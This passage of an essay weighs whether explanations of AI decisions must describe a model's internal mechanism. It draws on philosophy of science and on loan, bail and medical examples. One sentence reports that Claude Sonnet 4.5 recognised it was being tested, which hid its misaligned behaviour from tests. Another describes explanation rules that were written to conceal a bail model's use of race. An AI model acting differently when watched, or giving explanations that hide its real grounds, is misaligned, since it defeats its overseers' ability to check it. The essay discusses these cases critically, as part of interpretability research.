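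They also asked people to rate how well the labels fit lists of words typical of each concept in the training text. Raters gave the automatic labels 3.98 out of 5 and labels written by other people 3.50. These ratings are good evidence that the labels suit the word lists, but not evidence of what the trained model does with each concept.

Information can also travel by more than one route. Training penalises overlap between the labelled and unlabelled concepts, but the measured overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training. If a bank switched off a concept labelled "postcode" in such a model, the model might still get the same information from the unlabelled concepts or the residual.

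Steerling-8B also scores the words of the prompt, using Integrated Gradients with the mask token as the baseline. This baseline is better than most because the model was trained on masked text. However, the calculation also uses blends of a word and the mask, which training did not include. Masking the word and running the model again is a more direct test of the word's effect.

The links to training data are the weakest of the explanations. For each passage of output, the software retrieves similar passages from an index of about 11 billion. Madsen and colleagues state that these links show similarity, not influence. The similarity is also measured indirectly, because the vectors in the index come from a different model. A third network is trained to translate Steerling-8B's hidden states into that model's format before the search. The team's argument that retrieval reflects how the model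 itself represents a text assumes that the same network handles both prediction and retrieval, which is not the case here.

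## The argument that an explanation must describe the mechanism

Even Steerling-8B, which its developers meant people to read, leaves most of its mechanism unexplained. So if a genuine explanation has to describe the mechanism, hardly any explanation of a large model qualifies. The case for this demand has four steps:

1. To explain an outcome is to say what produced it.
2. The model's internal computation produced the outcome.
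3. Feature scores, training examples and reasons worded for a listener do not describe that computation.
4. Therefore, they do not explain the outcome.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, quotes a similar charge from Babic and colleagues, who called post-hoc explanation "fool's gold" that gives people only "ersatz understanding" of a model. The four-step argument goes further than Rudin's, which relied on explanations sometimes predicting the wrong output. It implies that even rules that matched every decision of a bank's neural network would not explain the network's refusals.

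### Whether explaining means describing a mechanism

In 2000, the philosophers of science Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined a mechanism as parts and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. On their account, biologists explain how one nerve cell signals to another by describing the steps, from the first cell's release of molecules to their effect on the second.

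Craver later used this account to distinguish explanation from prediction. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that accurately predict a nerve cell's electrical impulse. Craver argued that the equations alone do not explain the impulse, because they don't describe the channels that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. He held that the mechanism itself explains the impulse, whether or not anyone understands it, and that texts and diagrams only represent the mechanism.

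Bas van Fraassen argued instead, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. The question involves a fact, the alternatives the asker has in mind, and the kind of relation that would make an answer relevant. A tower's height normally explains the length of its shadow. But in a story van Fraassen tells, the owner chose the height so that the shadow would reach a certain terrace at sunset. The shadow then explains the height to someone who asks why the tower is so tall.

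*Explanation from Specification* (2020) applies van Fraassen's theory to machine learning in science. A chemist who uses a network to classify molecules can decide in advance that a relevant answer must name a part of the molecule. Similarly, an applicant may ask which fact about her led to the refusal, while an engineer asks which steps inside the model led to it. If van Fraassen is right, only the engineer's question needs an answer that describes the mechanism.

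Van Fraassen's theory may allow too much, however. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that it puts no limits on what counts as relevant. Under the theory, if a loan officer thought star signs mattered, an applicant's star sign could explain to him why she was refused a loan. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also wants explanations of AI to suit their audience, but he rejects van Fraassen's theory because he thinks it lacks any objectivity.

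James Woodward's theory, which Buijsman (2023) sets out in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, avoids this problem without requiring a mechanism. An explanation consists of a generalisation about how one thing changes with another, plus a statement of the actual value. It has to meet three conditions:

- The generalisation and the statement are at least approximately true.
- Together they give the outcome that occurred.
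- The generalisation correctly gives a different outcome for at least one change that someone could make.

Among people with high savings, the bank's model approves those with a high income and refuses the rest. This applicant has high savings but not a high income. Together, the generalisation and the facts about her imply that she would be refused, as she was, and correctly imply that she would have got the loan with a high income. Her star sign doesn't explain the refusal, because changing it wouldn't change the decision. The explanation by income succeeds whether the bank's program adds the features, multiplies them or checks income first.

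Craver could reply that this leaves the generalisation unexplained. It does, and anyone who asks why income matters to the model will have to examine the model's mechanism. But the applicant asked why she was refused, and the explanation identifies something that made the difference. So the claim that explaining an outcome means saying what produced it is plausible only if "what produced it" can include more than the mechanism.

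### Giving up explanation and keeping understanding

Páez accepts the argument's conclusion but doesn't think it matters much. He says an explanation in the traditional sense must be true and reveal the causes or laws behind the outcome. He thinks nobody can meet this standard for models such as deep neural networks, so research should aim at understanding, which people can gain from something partly false. A metro map distorts the distances between stations, and this helps passengers understand the network. An engineer can use Newtonian physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, although strictly speaking Newton's theory is false.

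He says a simplified model of an AI system must be as faithful as possible to the original and completely open about its limits. He also thinks people can't understand a single decision without some grasp of the whole system. Someone who knows only that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth can't say what a huge volcanic eruption would do to temperatures. Similarly, an applicant who knows only that her income was too low may have no idea what would happen if she changed jobs and moved house.

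Páez probably overstated his case when he wrote that nobody could trace a network's successes and failures to particular causal paths in its hidden layers. Anthropic's researchers have since traced two such paths in the addition of 36 and 59. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are explainable. One way to reconcile this with Páez's view is to say that a complete list of a network's multiplications would accurately describe what produced the output, but nobody could understand it. If so, the mechanist's standard can be met, but meeting it would not by itself help anyone.

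### Causes near and far

The model's internal computation produced the refusal, but it wasn't the only cause. In Woodward's theory, something is a cause of an outcome if intervening on it changes the outcome. Raising the applicant's income changes the decision. Removing some past borrowers from the training data and retraining may also change it, and so may changing a state inside the model.

People explain beliefs by several causes without treating them as competing explanations. A doctor believes a child has measles because she saw the rash, because her teachers taught her what such a rash means, and because of activity in her brain. With a different rash, different teachers or different brain activity, she might have believed something else. Her colleagues would normally ask about the rash, and a medical school reviewing its teaching would ask about her training.

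A defender of the four-step argument can reply that past borrowers affect the decision only through the parameters. Once training has ended, destroying their records makes no difference to the applicant, while changing the parameters does. But the early layers of a network also affect the output only through the later ones. If only the nearest cause counted, the last addition alone would explain every score, and most of the mechanism would be as irrelevant as the records. Machamer, Darden and Craver include the starting condition in their definition of a mechanism, so even a mechanistic explanation of the refusal has to mention what the bank entered about the applicant.

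The nearest cause of an output can also fail to answer the question being asked. Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020), which questions whether AI has a distinctive "black box problem", distinguishes causes from justifications. Pedeferri's 2021 summary quotes her comparison with someone who, when asked for the reasons behind an answer, describes "how their neurons are firing". An account of a model's activations would be just as unhelpful to an applicant who wants to know whether the bank had good grounds to refuse her.

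Still, not every list of features or documents is an explanation. Someone who cites a distant cause needs evidence that it affected the output, and a document's resemblance to the output is not enough.

### Whether simplified explanations are like scientific models

Feature scores don't describe the computation. Fleisher grants that LIME's weighted sum works quite differently from a neural network and sometimes predicts different outputs. He argues that it can still give people real understanding, because successful scientific models also contain deliberate misrepresentations, called idealisations.

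His main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature. It assumes that the molecules take up almost no space and never attract one another. Another example is a model biologists use to explain how vampire bats could evolve the habit of feeding blood to bats that failed to find any that night. It assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. People can learn something about gases or bats from these models even though both are false.

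Fleisher names three benefits of idealisation, and finds each of them in LIME:

- **Simplification:** people can follow a short weighted sum, but not a deep network.
- **Flagging:** the gas law sets the forces between molecules to zero to show that they hardly matter. LIME likewise gives a weight of zero to features that hardly matter near this input.
- **Focus:** the bat model ignores real influences to isolate the benefit of sharing. LIME ignores large changes to the input, because small ones are more useful to someone seeking a loan.

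But physicists know when the gas law fails, for example at high pressure, and they have a more accurate equation for those cases. *SIDEs* (2024) contrasts the law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the institute assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. It later removed this assumption because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. Both models contain falsehoods, but the one about roads distorted the comparison people wanted to make between roads and farms. An idealisation is acceptable when its users know what it distorts and can tell that the distortion doesn't affect their question.

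LIME often fails this test. Its approximation of Model A would approve an applicant with a high income but no savings, whom Model A refuses. She cannot tell this from the weights, but the bank could warn her, because the software can report how far the approximation departs from the model on altered copies of her application and where the gap is largest.

The three benefits don't distinguish a useful idealisation from a harmful one either. The rules that Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote to hide a bail model's use of race had all three. They were simple, they presented race as irrelevant by leaving it out, and they focused on features the law students cared about. They also matched nearly all of the model's predictions. Fleisher treats the benefits only as evidence that can be overridden, and says that a bank that owes an applicant a justification must cite what really drove the decision. He also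 admits that successful uses of these methods may be rare at present, since LIME and SHAP often disagree, but he claims that nothing in principle prevents the methods from giving understanding.

That claim seems right, but it supports explanations of behaviour more than explanations of mechanism. The gas law comes with a simplified picture of molecules that explains why the law holds, whereas LIME's sum comes with no picture of the network's internal workings. Anthropic's attribution graphs are a closer parallel to the gas law, because they replace the neurons with simpler features and show how much the replacement failed to predict.

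The defence also works better for some audiences than others. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that imperfect explanations can help scientists understand nature, but it assumes that researchers can freely examine the model. Researchers can then test an idealised explanation themselves, whereas an applicant who has only a letter from the bank has to trust the explanation.

### Whether people meet the same standard

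People can't describe the mechanism of their own decisions. A judge can list the factors behind a sentence but can't describe how her brain weighed them, and she may have come up with her stated reasons after deciding. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, conclude that critics often hold AI to an unrealistically high standard.

Zerilli and colleagues rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished between explaining behaviour by a system's physics, by its design, and by treating it as having beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday to save money for a house, her beliefs and desires explain her choice, and describing her neurons would not explain it better. They want AI systems to explain decisions at a similar level. An insurer could tell a driver which factors counted for and against her, or that she would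 have got the cheapest rate if she had done at most 10% of her driving at night. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli argues that the field is broadly right to put readable explanations ahead of complete ones, and even realistic ones.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that AI may be as transparent as people but thinks it should still meet a higher standard. Human thought is hidden, but it evolved slowly, works in much the same way in everyone, and has a long record. AI systems learn from different data, serve different goals and change quickly, so their hidden processes can produce mistakes that no person would make. He worries about new forms of discrimination and the possible destruction of humanity. The X-ray networks that relied on side markers are a less serious example of such mistakes, because a radiologist would not diagnose an infection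 from the letter L, even if she couldn't say how she recognised one.

Other philosophers reply that beliefs and desires are sometimes the wrong level for explaining a machine. Before a Boeing 737 Max crashed in Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people, its control system repeatedly pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers had to know that the design relied on a single sensor, which had failed, and not just that the system "believed" the nose was too high. A machine's design is also far easier to inspect and change than a brain. *Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn’t excuse* (2021) adds that readable models help people see where to trust them, which matters most when the data change.

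Zerilli and colleagues think the standard should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. They would accept a stricter standard for AI if it could become much more accurate and less biased than people. Their comparison is a good reason not to demand the mechanism behind every refused loan, but a weaker reason to accept a machine's stated reasons as readily as a person's. Hill's contrast justifies asking for more evidence about AI, though some of it could come from tests of the AI's behaviour.

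### Testing instead of explaining

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan argues that people usually want explanations as a means to something else, such as justified trust or protection from discrimination, and can often get it more directly. An investigator checking whether a lender discriminates can compare its decisions across groups and look for bias in the training data. Buijsman reports London's similar argument about medicine, that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that trials of whether a treatment works are a better guide than theories of why it should.

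Buijsman answers that aspirin is a treatment, while many AI systems make or support decisions. A doctor who can't explain how aspirin works can still say why she prescribed it to this patient. He also doubts that testing can replace reasons in individual cases. A high average accuracy doesn't show whether the model is right about this patient. Software can flag that the patient is unlike those in the training data, but it can't show whether the model handled the case sensibly. If a doctor and a model reach different conclusions from the same symptoms, a list of those symptoms won't show which is right. He concedes that only experiments can show whether people catch more mistakes when they see a model's reasons.

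Páez objects more generally that people who change inputs and watch the outputs learn only rough regularities, and need to know how the model works to say what would happen in other cases. This is too strict for an applicant who wants to know about one specific change, since the bank can run the model with that change, but it is a serious objection when nobody can yet test the cases that matter.

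Tests can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed its misaligned behaviour, so the researchers needed access to its internals.

According to Buijsman, Krishnan allows that science and public trust may require interpretability, but regards it as one tool among many against discrimination. Muralidharan and Savulescu likewise argue that fairness, trustworthiness, contestability and planning don't depend on revealing how an algorithm works internally, and that other means serve them better.

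### What each purpose requires

The four-step argument fails as a general rule because inputs and training data also cause a model's outputs. It does refute the claim that feature scores, training examples or tailored reasons describe the model's internal steps. Whether a person needs to know those steps depends on what she plans to do with the explanation.

| Purpose | What the explanation must be faithful to | Reason |
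|---|---|---|
| Repairing a model | The internal computation if engineers will edit it; the effect of the training data if they will retrain the model | A repair works only if it changes a cause of the fault. Engineers who retrain an X-ray model on images without side markers need not know which layer detected the markers. |
| Contesting a decision | Input-output behaviour, for this application and similar ones | The applicant has to show that a wrong or forbidden fact changed her result. A court can check this by having the bank rerun the model with only that fact changed. |
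| Crediting data owners | The effect of the training data | Owners deserve credit for what their records changed, whether the program stores every record or only their mean. |
| Predicting behaviour on new inputs | Input-output behaviour if someone can run the model on a fair sample of those inputs; otherwise the internal computation | Multiplying two features and taking the smaller one give the same results on every yes/no application, so those results can't show what the model will do at (0.5, 0.5). |
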